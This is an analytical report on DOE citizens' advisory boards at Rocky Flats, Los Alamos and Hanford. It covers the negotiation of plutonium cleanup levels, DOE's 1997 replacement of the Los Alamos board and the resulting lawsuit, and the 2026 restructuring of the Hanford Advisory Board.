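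The agencies instead aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, which corresponded to roughly 100 picocuries per gram. They then halved that level to "further ensure broad community support", according to DOE's history. They proposed 50 picocuries per gram in late 2002 and adopted it in June 2003, nearly seven years after the first number.

The final level would also greatly reduce the dose to people who might move in if the legal controls failed. By the agencies' preliminary figures, an adult living on soil at 50 picocuries per gram, with the usual share of americium, would receive about 11 millirem a year, compared with about 140 at 651 picocuries per gram. Under RAC's harsher assumptions, a rancher's child would still receive more than the dose limit at 50.

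The citizens' review probably mattered most because it gave the public bargaining power. The law would have let the agencies keep a level of several hundred. But by 2002 the public had a much lower number from credible scientists whom the agencies had not chosen, and DOE wanted to begin its major soil removals without another fight.

### What stayed deeper down

The stricter level applied to surface soil. In exchange, the agreement allowed considerably more contamination to remain deeper in the ground.

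The agencies had a reasonable argument for this. Plutonium is most dangerous when people inhale it, and wind can lift dust only from the surface. Removing deep soil would therefore prevent less harm than spending the same money near the surface. The agencies also considered RAC's rancher an extreme case, since no family was going to live on the dirtiest part of a wildlife refuge and eat only what grew there. Later studies found that plutonium at the site was essentially insoluble and moved almost entirely on particles that water could carry.

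Residents who wanted all the plutonium removed disagreed with the bargain. Plutonium stays radioactive for tens of thousands of years, and they doubted that any fence, deed or government office would last that long. The particle studies did not entirely reassure them either, because Litaor had warned that heavy rain could physically move the plutonium. The same studies found that in parts of the site, the action levels then in force might not keep streams within the state's plutonium standard.

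It is hard to say how many people accepted the compromise. DOE reports broad acceptance, citing a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In that survey, 22 of 24 local stakeholders were at least somewhat confident that the cleanup would protect people. But Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship's *Engaged Public Overwhelmingly Rejects* examined the 115 comments that the agencies received on the proposal and concluded that the commenters overwhelmingly rejected it. Neither group was a random sample. People who write to an agency are often the angriest, and 24 stakeholders can't represent the Denver suburbs.

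### Checking the finished work

As the cleanup neared its end in 2004, members of the board and local governments asked for independent experts to check the results. The regulators' close cooperation with DOE had sped up the cleanup, but because of it, some no longer considered the regulators independent.

DOE agreed to additional checks. A helicopter survey in June 2005 found no unknown contamination. Kaiser-Hill scanned the edges of the areas it had dug up, found small patches above the action level and removed them. DOE also hired the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education to examine cleaned land near the old drum storage area. Its tests showed that the area as a whole met the standard, but some spots exceeded 50 picocuries per gram.

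Both results could be correct, because the standard applied to averages over an area. Officials failed to explain this clearly, and many residents concluded that the cleanup had fallen short. DOE removed the spots, though it maintained that the law did not require this. Without the extra checks, the spots would probably have stayed in the ground.

GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006) found that DOE had not independently reviewed the quality of the data the regulators relied on. The citizens had obtained an independent calculation of the cleanup target, but nobody had independently checked all the measurements that showed whether the cleanup had met it.

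### The end of the board

Kaiser-Hill declared the physical work complete in October 2005. The following June, according to the Federal Register's *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board, Rocky Flats* (2006), the board's agenda included a presentation of its final report to the community and a vote to close. The board stopped operating that summer.

Leaders of other local boards thought a board should last longer. In a letter to DOE that month, they congratulated the department on the Rocky Flats and Fernald cleanups but urged it to keep a local board active until the regulators had finished their work (Bierer, Martin, Flanery et al., 2006). DOE did not expect the final regulatory decision on Rocky Flats until September.

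The Rocky Flats Stewardship Council took over from the board as the main local body. It also replaced a coalition of local governments that had gained influence as the cleanup advanced. Energy Communities Alliance's *The Politics of Cleanup* describes elected officials and their representatives as the community's dominant voice at the site by then. The council began with eight seats for governments and four for citizens, and planned to meet quarterly, whereas the board had met monthly. DOE, which had funded the board, also funds the council, through its office for closed sites.

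That office still has to answer questions about the land. The Department of Energy's *LM Presents 2025 Rocky Flats Site, Colorado, Annual Report Information* describes how the office presented its 2025 annual report through a site tour and an online public meeting. EPA reported that a five-year review could not determine whether the finished cleanup protects people and wildlife until researchers learn more about the risk from PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

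## Los Alamos: a board replaced by the agency it advised

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in northern New Mexico, has worked on nuclear weapons since 1943, whereas Fernald and Rocky Flats had stopped making weapons materials before their boards first met. DOE approved a citizens' board at Los Alamos in 1995, and quarrels soon began over whether it could discuss the weapons work or only the old contamination. In 1997 DOE dropped the members whose terms were expiring, turned down people the board had nominated for their seats, and picked the replacements itself. By late 1998, seven of the 13 members worked for the laboratory, used to work there, or held jobs that DOE funded.

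### Six percent of the laboratory

The University of California ran the laboratory under a contract with DOE. In 1998 the site had about 9,200 contract staff and 68 federal employees. For the 1999 budget year, DOE requested $893 million for defense programs at Los Alamos (71.5 percent of the laboratory's budget) and about $78 million for cleanup (roughly 6 percent). The board could advise only on the cleanup. Defense programs also acted as the site's landlord, so the officials the board advised did not run the site.

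Six counties and ten Pueblos, which are self-governing Native American communities, lie close enough for the laboratory to affect them. Many people there had mixed feelings about it. The government had taken private land to build the laboratory and kept its work secret. The laboratory later became one of the region's largest employers, and the town of Los Alamos grew prosperous and highly educated in one of the country's poorest states. The Peace Corps once trained recruits in the nearby towns of Chama and Taos because the poverty there resembled what they would find abroad.

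### The first board

The board took two years to form. In 1993, after 31 public interest groups met to discuss the idea, DOE set up an independent committee to recommend members. The committee wrote to more than 2,000 people, advertised on radio and television, and held public meetings in several towns. People who commented wanted a board that was independent, represented the whole region fairly and had no conflicts of interest. They also wanted DOE and the laboratory to commit to responding to its advice. DOE approved the proposed members in May 1995, and the board first met that September.

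Northern New Mexico had never had a forum like the board. People brought complaints about hiring, safety, land and the laboratory's dominance of the local economy, as well as objections to nuclear weapons. One person later told researchers who evaluated the board for DOE that "everyone tried to get through the door at once". The members had to agree on what to discuss, first among themselves and then with DOE. Few of them had worked together before, and neither DOE nor the laboratory had much experience dealing with the public.

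The most serious dispute was about new waste. DOE proposed to make pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, at Los Alamos, which would add to the radioactive waste there. The board tried to examine whether this was necessary. In the Los Alamos Study Group's *Letter to Al Alm* (1997), addressed to the head of DOE's cleanup program, the activist Greg Mello wrote that the board had been "repeatedly castigated and even threatened with extinction" for straying outside its mandate.

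Mello thought the board was right to stray, because no other citizens' body was looking at the question. A board that discussed only how to manage the waste would in effect endorse DOE's decision to produce it. If DOE wanted purely technical advice, Mello added, it should ask technicians, because citizens chosen to represent different parts of the community would naturally ask political questions.

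DOE had a case too. It had created the local boards to advise its cleanup office, which had no authority over weapons production, so the officials who received the board's advice on pits could not act on it, however good it was. Time spent on pits also left the board less time for contaminated groundwater, which worried many of the same neighbors. Mello led a group that opposed DOE on weapons policy. Members and staff later gave the evaluators conflicting accounts of the board's first two years, but they did not dispute that the board and DOE had struggled to agree on the board's scope.

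### The summer of 1997

By the end of July, DOE was already looking for new members. It wrote to local organizations, including Mello's, to ask for nominations, and officials from headquarters met with local and tribal governments. Mello refused to suggest anyone until DOE guaranteed the board's independence.

The existing board was still at work. The Department of Energy (1997) announced a public meeting on August 12 in a treatment center near the town of Mora. That month the board also nominated its own candidates for the vacant seats, including five members whose terms were expiring. DOE did not accept the candidates, and the regular meetings stopped.

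The Secretary of Energy had decided not to reappoint anyone whose two-year term expired that year. DOE's local office then chose eight replacements, looking for people who were interested in cleanup and the laboratory's environmental issues, could work in a team and had a history of community service. These criteria are the best surviving evidence of DOE's reasons for replacing the members. The department seems to have wanted people who would stick to the cleanup and get along, after two years in which the board had struggled to hold a productive discussion with DOE, with the public or among its own members.

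None of these criteria, though reasonable for volunteers, required the new members to hold a range of opinions, and "ability to work in a team" can easily exclude people who object to what the team is doing. Bingham, an outsider, had also looked for cooperative people at Fernald, but at Los Alamos the agency under scrutiny decided which of its own critics were cooperative.

The new board met informally from October 1997 and began regular public meetings the following spring. Over the next six months or so, several of the remaining original members resigned or stopped coming.

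### The lawsuit

Kathy Sanchez, an original member still on the board, sued along with some of the people DOE had turned down. They asked a federal court to cancel the new appointments and make DOE act on the old board's nominations. They also wanted DOE to work out a fair selection process with the board and to suspend meetings until the case was settled. In their favor, the board's mission statement had said the board would choose replacements for departing members, but DOE's manual gave its officials sole authority over appointments and let them remove members without cause.

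Judge Mechem dismissed *Sanchez v. Pena* that July, mainly because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a legal injury that a court could remedy (Mechem, 1998). Nobody had a right to a seat on the board. The former members said they had lost the chance to give independent advice, but Mechem ruled that the law did not protect that chance, because DOE had "the absolute right to disregard any input" from the board.

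The plaintiffs also argued that DOE had violated FACA's requirement of balanced membership by appointing three people with ties to the laboratory or the department. Mechem treated balance as a political judgment that Congress had left to the agency. The opinion cited an earlier case suggesting that people with a direct interest could sue if an agency ignored the requirement altogether, but the plaintiffs had not alleged that the new members failed to meet DOE's own criteria for residence or diversity.

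Mechem also questioned whether laboratory employees were a problem, arguing that nobody had more at stake in a cleanup than someone who worked at the contaminated site every day. One of the plaintiffs also had ties to the laboratory. The point about workers' risks is fair, and union members had served usefully at Fernald, but it is less convincing as an answer to worries about independence. An employee may care deeply about safety and still hesitate to criticize the employer in public, especially on a question like pit production that affects jobs.

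Sanchez's own complaint failed too. The new board had replaced consensus with majority votes, and Sanchez argued that this shut out minority views. Mechem noted that Sanchez could still take part and had not yet raised any issues with the new board.

The court confirmed that DOE could choose the members of its own board, but it did not decide whether DOE's choices were good. The plaintiffs did not appeal.

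### Who sat on the new board

In November 1998 the board had eight new members and five from the old board. Their jobs and backgrounds broke down as follows:

| Members in late 1998 | Number |
|---|---|
| Current laboratory employees | 3 |
| Former laboratory employee | 1 |
| Staff of tribal environmental departments, in jobs that DOE funded | 3 |
| Others | 6 |

The three tribal staff are the hardest to classify. They worked for Pueblo governments, which had their own grievances against the laboratory, and a tribal environmental officer might well press DOE harder than a retired shopkeeper would. But DOE funded their salaries. Even without them, nearly a third of the board had worked for the organization whose waste it was discussing.

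The board was ethnically diverse, with Hispanic and Anglo members and members from four Pueblos, which was significant in a region where the laboratory had developed apart from its neighbors. But the evaluators were concerned that people from government bodies, especially those connected to DOE, dominated the discussion, and that few members viewed the laboratory critically.

The terms of the last five original members ended that December. By January 1999 the board's entire membership had changed within about a year, which had not happened at any other local board.

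### "Very compliant"

The new board was more orderly. Members approved by-laws, a budget and a work plan, and set up committees on cleanup, waste, monitoring and outreach. The chair worked at the laboratory, knew how to run a meeting and treated people with respect. Most members saw no need for an outside facilitator because they seldom disagreed, and one explained that the board was "very compliant."

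Some of this efficiency came from avoiding arguments. The members had stopped deciding by consensus soon after the restructuring, and many preferred a prompt vote to a long discussion of opposing views. The chair began to reconsider after talking with the heads of other local boards in September 1998, and by the end of the year the board had a proposal to return to consensus.

DOE and the laboratory were also involved in the board's daily work. A full-time administrator employed by a DOE contractor kept the board's records in a private office, where the public could not easily see them. DOE was arranging a public library for them in its own building. The outreach committee included two DOE staff members and a former vice-chair of the board who worked in the laboratory's community relations office. The committee was trying to get favorable articles about the board into local newspapers, and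 it planned to learn what the public thought through a survey that the same office ran.

The board made less use of the regulators than it could have. Under its by-laws, it addressed recommendations only to DOE, though the state might get a copy as a courtesy. Several members worried that the state regulator was not fully independent either, because DOE supplemented the regulator's budget. Los Alamos also had no cleanup agreement like the one at Hanford, which bound DOE to deadlines and penalties.

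The new members were proud that they had taken over a board that had stopped meeting, learned to trust one another, and put together a program of work in about a year. They wanted to help DOE clean up the site and to explain complicated issues to their neighbors, and some resented critics who would not give them a fair hearing. They had also begun to test DOE. At their October 1998 meeting, the cleanup committee made several formal requests for information, and members were watching to see how DOE and the laboratory would respond.

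The people who had lost their seats did not think any of this made up for how the board had come about. They said that DOE had silenced them and the wider community, and that DOE and the laboratory were ignoring local concerns as they always had. Some people complained that a citizens' board had become a "DOE board". In the lawsuit, the former members had complained that the new board was failing to take up issues the old one had raised. Other plaintiffs, who had never served, had said that the new board's dominant members were unwilling to put the communities' interests ahead of the laboratory's.

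The evaluators largely shared the concern about independence, and their view carries extra weight because DOE had commissioned the study. They found that DOE had damaged the board's credibility by controlling recruitment and taking part in the board's publicity. They did not doubt the members' good intentions, but found that few members saw why the board needed to be more independent or to include DOE's critics. DOE's staff had taken over the selection of members and were unsure how to give it back.

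This comes closer to capture than anything at Fernald or Rocky Flats. DOE controlled who sat on the board, had narrowed what it could discuss, and had changed its membership after the board became inconvenient, so DOE did not need to tell the new members what to think. How much the change harmed the cleanup is less clear, because the new board had barely begun to make recommendations when the evaluators visited. They could already see harm to public trust, which DOE had created the boards mainly to gain.

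### After the rebuilding

DOE gave back part of the selection process. The chair helped recruit the members who joined in January 1999. By 2002, when Bradbury and colleagues visited, the board recruited its own candidates for 21 seats and DOE appointed them, which was closer to how most other local boards had always chosen members. The members again made recommendations by consensus. They had an office in Santa Fe, about 35 miles from the laboratory, and three contract staff, including a technical advisor. A DOE official tracked every recommendation and reported monthly on those still open.

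DOE kept the final say over the board's membership, as it did at the other sites, and members still came from a range of communities. The Northern New Mexico Citizens' Advisory Board's *NNMCAB Members as of June 2019* (2019) lists a vice-chair from Taos Pueblo and members from Santa Fe, Española, Los Alamos and several other Pueblos.

The narrower scope also lasted. At a meeting in Taos in June 2000, Menice Manzanares told the audience that the board's mission was to focus on the laboratory's cleanup program (Northern New Mexico Citizens' Advisory Board, 2000). The officials who normally represented the state regulator and EPA were both absent, though another EPA employee was in the audience. The board's later advice dealt with cleanup, waste storage and related problems.

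The Northern New Mexico Citizens' Advisory Board gives 1997 as the year of its charter on its website and does not mention the board that met from 1995. The current board's stated subjects are the same cleanup matters that the other local boards advise on. These matter to residents, but they do not include whether the laboratory should take on work that produces more waste. In *DOE Strengthens Hanford Advisory Board, Empowers Local Community* (August 2026), the Department of Energy presented the framework used at Los Alamos and six other sites as the model for changing the board at Hanford.

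### What a working laboratory keeps outside the room

Over time, cleanup, the board's subject, became an even smaller part of the laboratory. The cleanup office provided only about 4 percent of DOE's funding for Los Alamos in 2001, according to Bradbury and colleagues. In 2000, DOE had gained a new branch for its weapons work, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which became the laboratory's landlord and ran its day-to-day waste operations. The new agency therefore managed the waste that the laboratory was still producing, while the board advised the cleanup office about past waste.

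Radioactive waste creates problems that cross these administrative divisions. Waste from a new weapons program may need the same storage space as old waste, and contamination from both can reach the same aquifer. In 1998, members of the board at the Nevada Test Site, where the government had tested nuclear weapons, similarly found it hard to discuss groundwater or the transport of waste without touching on matters that belonged to other parts of DOE. The evaluators doubted that even a well-meaning local cleanup manager could do much about this.

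One remedy would be to widen the board's scope. Another, which the evaluators suggested for Los Alamos, would be to give people a different place to raise the questions the board has to leave out. There was little sign of such a place by 2002. Bradbury and colleagues found that the laboratory's other programs did little to consult the public beyond what environmental law required, and people at several sites told them that the rest of DOE had not adopted the cleanup office's more open approach.

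Limited access to information made the problem worse. Mello wrote in the letter that members of the first board had found documents very hard to get, and blamed DOE for failing to make its contractor hand them over. A federal rule that took effect in August 1997 made most records produced under such contracts government property. The public could then, in principle, request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but one of the act's nine exemptions covers classified material. A board at a weapons laboratory can therefore face both a contractor that is slow to release records and a government that may lawfully withhold them.

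Secrecy about weapons can also extend to the cleanup. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Nuclear Security Administration had the cleanup project's website taken offline. It was still largely unavailable when Bradbury and colleagues did their study the next year, and anyone who wanted the project's documents had to visit a reading room in Los Alamos. There may have been good security reasons for the restriction, since cleanup reports can describe where dangerous materials are. But the board's members could not see what it covered, so they could not judge whether it was wider than necessary.

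DOE has always accepted some duty to inform the boards. In a pamphlet on the New Mexico board, the Department of Energy (2015) promised to keep members up to date on important issues and coming decisions through reports, presentations and discussions. This helps members follow DOE's work but lets DOE decide which issues are important enough to present. The board's mission statement calls for early access to information and allows members to request independent technical advice. Neither provision gives members a right to see documents that DOE or the laboratory refuses to release.

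Groups outside the board have put pressure on DOE in other ways. The watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued DOE over neglected cleanup work and settled in 2022 after six years. The settlement required extensive cleanup at Los Alamos and repairs to a long-broken system for monitoring polluted runoff. "It's now a legal obligation on the part of DOE," said the group's director, Jay Coghlan. Unlike the dismissed board members, the group did not need a right to give advice in order to press its claim.

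The state has even more power. On December 4, 2026, New Mexico's environment department moved to revoke a hazardous-waste permit at the country's only underground repository for nuclear waste and threatened DOE with stiffer sanctions. The dispute concerns 2,600 drums of waste at Los Alamos that the state considers dangerous (Associated Press, 2026). The citizens' board could recommend that DOE deal with the same drums, but it has no authority over permits.

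## Hanford: a board of organized interests, and its replacement in 2026

Hanford, on the Columbia River in southeastern Washington State, is the country's largest cleanup site, and for 32 years it had the largest citizens' board. Unlike the Los Alamos board, which advised only DOE, the Hanford Advisory Board also advised the two regulators with power over DOE. Most of its members were chosen by the organizations they represented, such as tribes, unions, cities and environmental groups. On August 12, 2026, DOE announced that about 20 people of its own choosing would replace the board in October and advise only DOE.

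### The agreement behind the board

Hanford produced more than two-thirds of the government's plutonium between 1944 and the late 1980s. The Hanford Advisory Board's *2004 Annual Report* (2004) counts over 1,400 waste sites there, in addition to 177 underground tanks that now hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste. The Columbia River flows through the site toward Oregon, and three tribes have treaty interests in the area. Many local livelihoods also depended on Hanford, which supported an estimated 36 percent of non-farm jobs in the two closest counties in 1997, according to Bradbury and Branch's evaluation for DOE (1999).

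In 1989 DOE signed the Tri-Party Agreement, a cleanup deal with EPA and the Washington State Department of Ecology (Ecology). The agreement sets milestones, which are tasks with legally enforceable deadlines. DOE must negotiate with its regulators to change a milestone, and the agencies have put major changes out for public comment before making them final.

This gave the board's advice more weight than it would have had on its own. DOE could turn down a recommendation with a polite letter, but if Ecology agreed with the board, Ecology could hold out for the recommendation in the negotiations. DOE managers therefore had to consider whether a regulator might agree with the board's advice. The regulators had opened local offices to oversee the cleanup, and they sent senior managers to the board's meetings. Bradbury and Branch found that Hanford's regulators took more responsibility for the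 board's success than regulators did at most other sites.

The board had a chance to use this position in 2010, when the agencies were renegotiating the cleanup of the Central Plateau, the part of Hanford that contains the tanks and the old chemical plants. It commented on DOE's strategy in February. The agencies published their proposed changes in May, the board responded in June, and the agencies settled the new terms in October. The Hanford Advisory Board's *HAB Annual Report 2010* (2011) lists the board's contribution to these "landmark changes" among its main accomplishments. The dates fit that claim, but they don't show which terms would have been different without the board.

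### Who held the seats

The three agencies designed the board together. In 1993 they hired mediators from the Keystone Center, which had run the national dialogue on federal cleanups. The mediators asked people around the region what they wanted from a board, identified ten interests that needed representation, and grouped them so that none would dominate. Many of the first members already knew one another from two earlier panels, one on the site's future uses and one on the tank waste.

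Most organizations with a seat picked their own member and an alternate. EPA and Ecology recruited the at-large members, who represented no organization, and the representatives of non-union, non-management cleanup workers. DOE headquarters had to approve everyone's term, but it usually chose from names others had proposed. The board had 31 seats for much of its history and 38 by 2025.

The tribes were reluctant to join at first. They are sovereign nations that deal with DOE government to government, and they did not want to become just another group of stakeholders. By 1998 the Yakama and Nez Perce had members on the board, while the Umatilla took part without a regular seat.

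Before agreeing to serve, the first members got the agencies to promise that the board could find its own issues, set its agenda, control its spending and have some staff of its own. The agencies also promised that senior managers would listen and respond. DOE still managed the budget, but the board helped choose its professional facilitators and used their office as its address to show that it was separate from DOE.

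Giving seats to organizations let many members do board work as part of their jobs, and Bradbury and Branch thought the board's "incredible workload" was probably possible only for that reason. Members could also report back through their organizations' newsletters and meetings. The at-large members had no such channel, and some told the evaluators they weren't sure how to reach the public they were supposed to represent.

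The arrangement also made the board large and quarrelsome. Its meetings often involved more than 50 people, and in 1998 it met eight times a year for two days each. Members complained of fatigue and of personal attacks that nobody had managed to stop.

### How the board reached agreement

Each major issue had an "issue manager", a committee member who gathered information, worked with agency staff and drafted the advice. The committee had to agree on the draft before it went to the full board, which edited the text together on a screen. The board almost always decided by consensus, so a member could block advice that ignored an important interest. When a disagreement held up a meeting, the chair often sent those who disagreed most strongly to work it out among themselves.

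It took the members years to get used to this. Todd Martin, who chaired the board in 2004 and had been there from the start, wrote that before the board and its predecessors existed, debate about Hanford "resembled a barfight". In the early years some members organized a walkout to prevent a vote, one staged a mock takeover of a meeting, and a chair resigned in the middle of another meeting. Members sometimes blocked advice because of unrelated quarrels. Martin wrote that such behavior was unthinkable by 2004.

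The Hanford Advisory Board sent its finished advice to all three agencies, which had to reply in writing. *HAB Consensus Advice #324* (2026), on building trust through public involvement, is addressed to named officials at DOE, Ecology and EPA. Readers could compare the agencies' replies, and a regulator that agreed with the board could say so publicly.

### An audit DOE agreed to

Advice #48 is the clearest case of DOE doing what the board asked. The board wanted an outside review of the overhead costs that Hanford's main contractor charged. DOE commissioned one, and in early 1997 the reviewers told the board that overheads should fall by $13.5 million. The board's meeting notes describe the review as a response to its advice, so the board deserves credit for it.

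The proposed cut was less than 1 percent of DOE's budget request for Hanford's cleanup the following year, which came to about $1.7 billion. The advice was also easy for DOE to accept, since the department stood to save money and the contractor would bear the loss.

### Beryllium: a review, but not by outsiders

Workers at Hanford had used beryllium, a light metal, to make reactor fuel and in some tools. Breathing its dust can cause a lasting lung disease. The board gave DOE two pieces of advice on the danger in 2009, and in February 2010 it pressed for an independent review of the site's prevention program. It wanted well-qualified reviewers from outside DOE, preferably people who knew Hanford's workforce and its history with beryllium.

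The head of DOE's cleanup program, Inés Triay, ordered a review that year, but gave the job to DOE's own health and safety office. Several board members discussed with the inspectors how to conduct the review. The inspectors found that Hanford's new program was an improvement but had started too slowly. It still needed to identify the workers at risk and explain the danger to them.

The findings led to a plan with 239 actions. The head of the site's metal trades council and a group representing affected workers approved the plan. DOE had completed 69 of the actions when the board wrote its annual report, and staff regularly updated the board's safety committee.

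The board deserves only part of the credit because, by its own account, DOE had already promised sick workers an independent review and a say in choosing the reviewers. The board's advice helped hold DOE to the promise of an independent review, and the inspection was thorough enough to find real faults. But the board did not get reviewers from outside the department, and the reviewers' independence was a large part of why the citizens' study at Rocky Flats was persuasive.

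### Privatization: the advice DOE did not follow

The most important refusal concerned the tank waste. In the mid-1990s DOE planned to have private companies build and run plants to turn the waste into a stable solid. The companies would take on much of the financial risk, and DOE hoped competition between them would keep the price down.

In an early letter, Advice #18, the Hanford Advisory Board supported studying privatization as long as it cut overall costs, met the cleanup schedule, and protected workers, regulation and public involvement. The board objected to the timetable because DOE had allowed only 60 days of consultation on a drastic change to Hanford's largest program. In March 1996 it also urged Congress to create a national fund, similar to an insurance pool, to cover the risks of such projects (Hanford Advisory Board, 1996).

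DOE went ahead, and on July 24, 1996, it and Ecology changed the Tri-Party Agreement to allow privatization, according to a Department of Energy report. The agreement gave the board leverage when a regulator shared its doubts, but here the state agreed to the change, and the board had nobody else to turn to.

The board kept raising concerns and asked for regulation that would fully protect workers, the public and the environment throughout the project (Hanford Advisory Board, *Revised Meeting Summary*, 1997). By May 1997 both contractors were telling the board that DOE should carry more of the financial risk, which undercut one of the main reasons for hiring them on those terms. When Bradbury and Branch visited a year later, members named privatization as a major policy on which DOE had not followed their advice.

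DOE abandoned the approach in 2000, after the estimated cost had more than doubled, and hired a contractor to build a government-owned plant instead. The board had made lower cost its first condition, so its caution looks sensible in hindsight. But it had never asked DOE to drop the plan, and a longer consultation alone probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. The plant began treating tank waste only in October 2025.

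### How much 326 pieces of advice changed

By August 2026 the board had issued 326 pieces of advice, but in some of them it requested nothing new. In Advice #27, from August 1995, it backed the cleanup method that the agencies already preferred for contaminated soil near the old reactors. When agencies follow advice like this, it is little evidence of the board's influence.

Martin thought the board did best when it set out broad values before the agencies had decided what to do. He credited the board's early advice with several of Hanford's achievements, including the removal of corroding reactor fuel from pools near the river, the cleanup along the riverbank, and the construction of the waste treatment plant. He thought the board was less successful when it tried to adjust decisions the agencies had already made.

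This is plausible, and it fits what happened at Fernald, where the board gave its views on land use before the binding decisions. But it is very hard to check. The fuel was corroding within a quarter mile of the Columbia River, so DOE and its regulators had strong reasons of their own to move it. Many people outside the board also shared values such as protecting the river. The members probably made it harder for the agencies to neglect these projects, but nobody can say how differently the projects would have gone without the board.

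The board was useful for more than its advice. In *DOE overhauls the longtime Hanford Nuclear Reservation advisory board* (Frost, 2026), Anna King, a public radio reporter who has covered Hanford for nearly 20 years, said journalists often first heard about problems at the site in the board's meetings. Long-serving members also remembered where waste was buried and who had made past decisions. Ecology's spokesperson, Ryan Miller, told King for a separate report that his agency valued hearing a consensus directly from such a diverse group.

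The board gave less advice over time, averaging about 15 pieces a year through 2010 and fewer than six a year after that. It also met less often. The full board held eight meetings in 1998 and five in 2010, plus a special session. The Hanford Site's *Full Board Meeting Information* lists four meetings in 2024 and three in 2025, when a long government shutdown interrupted the board's work. The agencies had made many of the big decisions by then, which may explain part of the decline. DOE's slow approval of members explains another part.

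### Waiting for approval

DOE could weaken the board simply by not processing its paperwork. The board once went months without a meeting because half of its members' terms needed approval from headquarters. King's *Hanford Advisory Board Cools Heels Waiting For Energy Department* reported that the board had last met in early June and had nothing scheduled for October. Members worried that they were missing their chance to comment on the budget and on DOE's plan to fill a waste tunnel with grout. A DOE spokesperson said the department was close to settling the membership but gave no date for the next meeting.

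The problem returned on a larger scale. According to King in *Hanford Advisory Board stymied by slow federal government approvals*, DOE approved no new members after October 1, 2024, and about a dozen new and continuing members who were supposed to begin their terms in October 2025 were still waiting for approval months later. They could attend and speak as members of the public but not take part in the board's decisions.

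The Hanford Advisory Board's (2025) membership list from October 16, 2025, shows how many of its seats had become vacant. The table assumes ten at-large seats, the number Ecology gave in 2026.

| Interest | Seats | Had a primary member | Had only an alternate | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local governments | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Local business | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hanford workforce | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
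| Local environmental | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Regional citizen and environmental groups | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Public health | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tribal governments | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State of Oregon | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universities | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Public at large | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 38 | 18 | 5 | 15 |

The board was supposed to have about 70 people, including alternates, but the list names only 32, ten months before DOE announced that the board would shrink. DOE's delays may not explain every vacancy, because some organizations may not have nominated anyone.

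The three agencies were still recruiting in January 2026, when they jointly called for volunteers (Department of Energy, *Hanford Advisory Board Seeking New Members*, 2026). The remaining members also kept working. That spring the Hanford Advisory Board (2026) listed four recent pieces of advice, on commuting workers' safety, a contaminated building, cleanup priorities and public involvement.

That spring, the chair, Susan Coleman, warned DOE officials, "On Oct. 1 we won't have a board because we're all in the packet," meaning the stack of appointments awaiting approval. Kelly Snyder, the DOE official responsible for the board, replied that the department was taking longer to review members but that confirmations for Hanford were coming. *Hanford advisory group warns membership delays may jeopardize its work* (Beaver, 2026) reported the exchange in May.

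### The announcement of August 12

DOE's new Hanford manager, Ray Geimer, told the board about its replacement at a regular meeting in Richland. DOE had discussed the change internally for months, but the members had not heard about it. Tom Sicilia, who held one of Oregon's seats, said that a board known for speaking up fell silent.

From October 1, the board would have about 20 at-large members, who would speak only as individuals even if they belonged to a union or a tribe. Tribes could send nonvoting liaisons. Geimer said DOE was reviewing 25 candidates, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DOE plans to shrink Hanford board; state blasts move*. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026) reported that the White House would have a role in the selection, which DOE's announcement did not mention.

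DOE had always had the final say over who joined the board, but the change took away the organizations' power to nominate their own people. Under the old system, DOE could delay or reject a critic from an environmental group, but the group could then nominate another critic. After the change, DOE could fill the seat with someone the group had not nominated.

On the same day, DOE sent a letter ending a 2008 memorandum with EPA and Ecology that governed the board's makeup. The three agencies had tried for months to revise it but could not agree. DOE said it was open to negotiating a new one, but without one the board would stop advising the regulators after about 60 days. Losing that role may matter more than losing seats, because the regulators were the board's best route to influencing DOE.

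### The case for the new board

The Department of Energy said the change would strengthen the voice of people who live closest to Hanford, make the board more efficient and give more residents a chance to serve. It also said the new board would comply with FACA and follow the model the department used at its seven other sites.

Some of this is reasonable. Nearby residents face the most direct risks from an accident, and many of them depend on the site for work. In October 2025 the cities of Richland, Kennewick and Pasco each had a seat on the board but nobody filling it. A full board of 20 might also get more done than a 38-seat board with only 18 primary members, though DOE could have filled many of the old seats by approving people sooner.

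The comparison with other sites is accurate on size, since the cut would bring Hanford's board closer to the others (Barber 2026, *Following DOE cuts, HAB would be more like other EM panels*). But the other boards do not clearly show that members chosen as individuals work better than representatives of organizations. Idaho's board, which mostly chose its members as individuals, worked hard to recruit people with a range of opinions. But when Bradbury and Branch visited in 1998, almost half its members were retirees, two members from antinuclear groups had left, and some people in the state thought DOE controlled the board. Most members considered that reputation unfair.

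The legal argument is the weakest. DOE had run the Hanford board under FACA since 1994, and its announcement cited no rule that the old board had broken. Reserving seats for organizations with opposing interests is also one way to meet FACA's requirement of balanced membership.

Coleman, who had warned in the spring that there might soon be no board, supported the change. She told King that it would be good for a slow-moving board that often got stuck, and that everyone could still take part, though not in the same way. Her view deserves some weight because, as chair, she had seen how badly the vacancies hurt the board.

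### The case against it

Most of the other reactions that King (2026) collected in *US Department of Energy whittles down Hanford board* were hostile. Nikolas Peterson, who directs the watchdog group Hanford Challenge and was an alternate on the old board, called the new board a "DOE‑controlled forum" and said the department had removed everyone who pushed back. His claim goes further than the evidence, because DOE had not yet named the members and could still appoint union workers or critics. But DOE did not have to appoint them, and any it did appoint could not speak for an organization.

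People downstream had a different complaint. Simone Anter, a lawyer at the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper, said that what happens at Hanford affects health and the environment across the region. Sicilia, speaking for himself, said the region was losing a coalition that could argue together for protecting the river. DOE's emphasis on the site's closest neighbors offers little to people in Oregon, who live along the river but don't benefit from the site's jobs.

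For the tribes, the problem is that no voting member of the new board could speak for a tribal government. A Yakama citizen could still join, but only to give a personal opinion, and a liaison could speak for the Yakama government but could not vote. The old board had not served all three tribes well by the end, since the Nez Perce had nobody on the October 2025 list and the Umatilla had only an alternate. But each tribe had a voting seat that it could fill with its own nominee, subject to DOE's approval.

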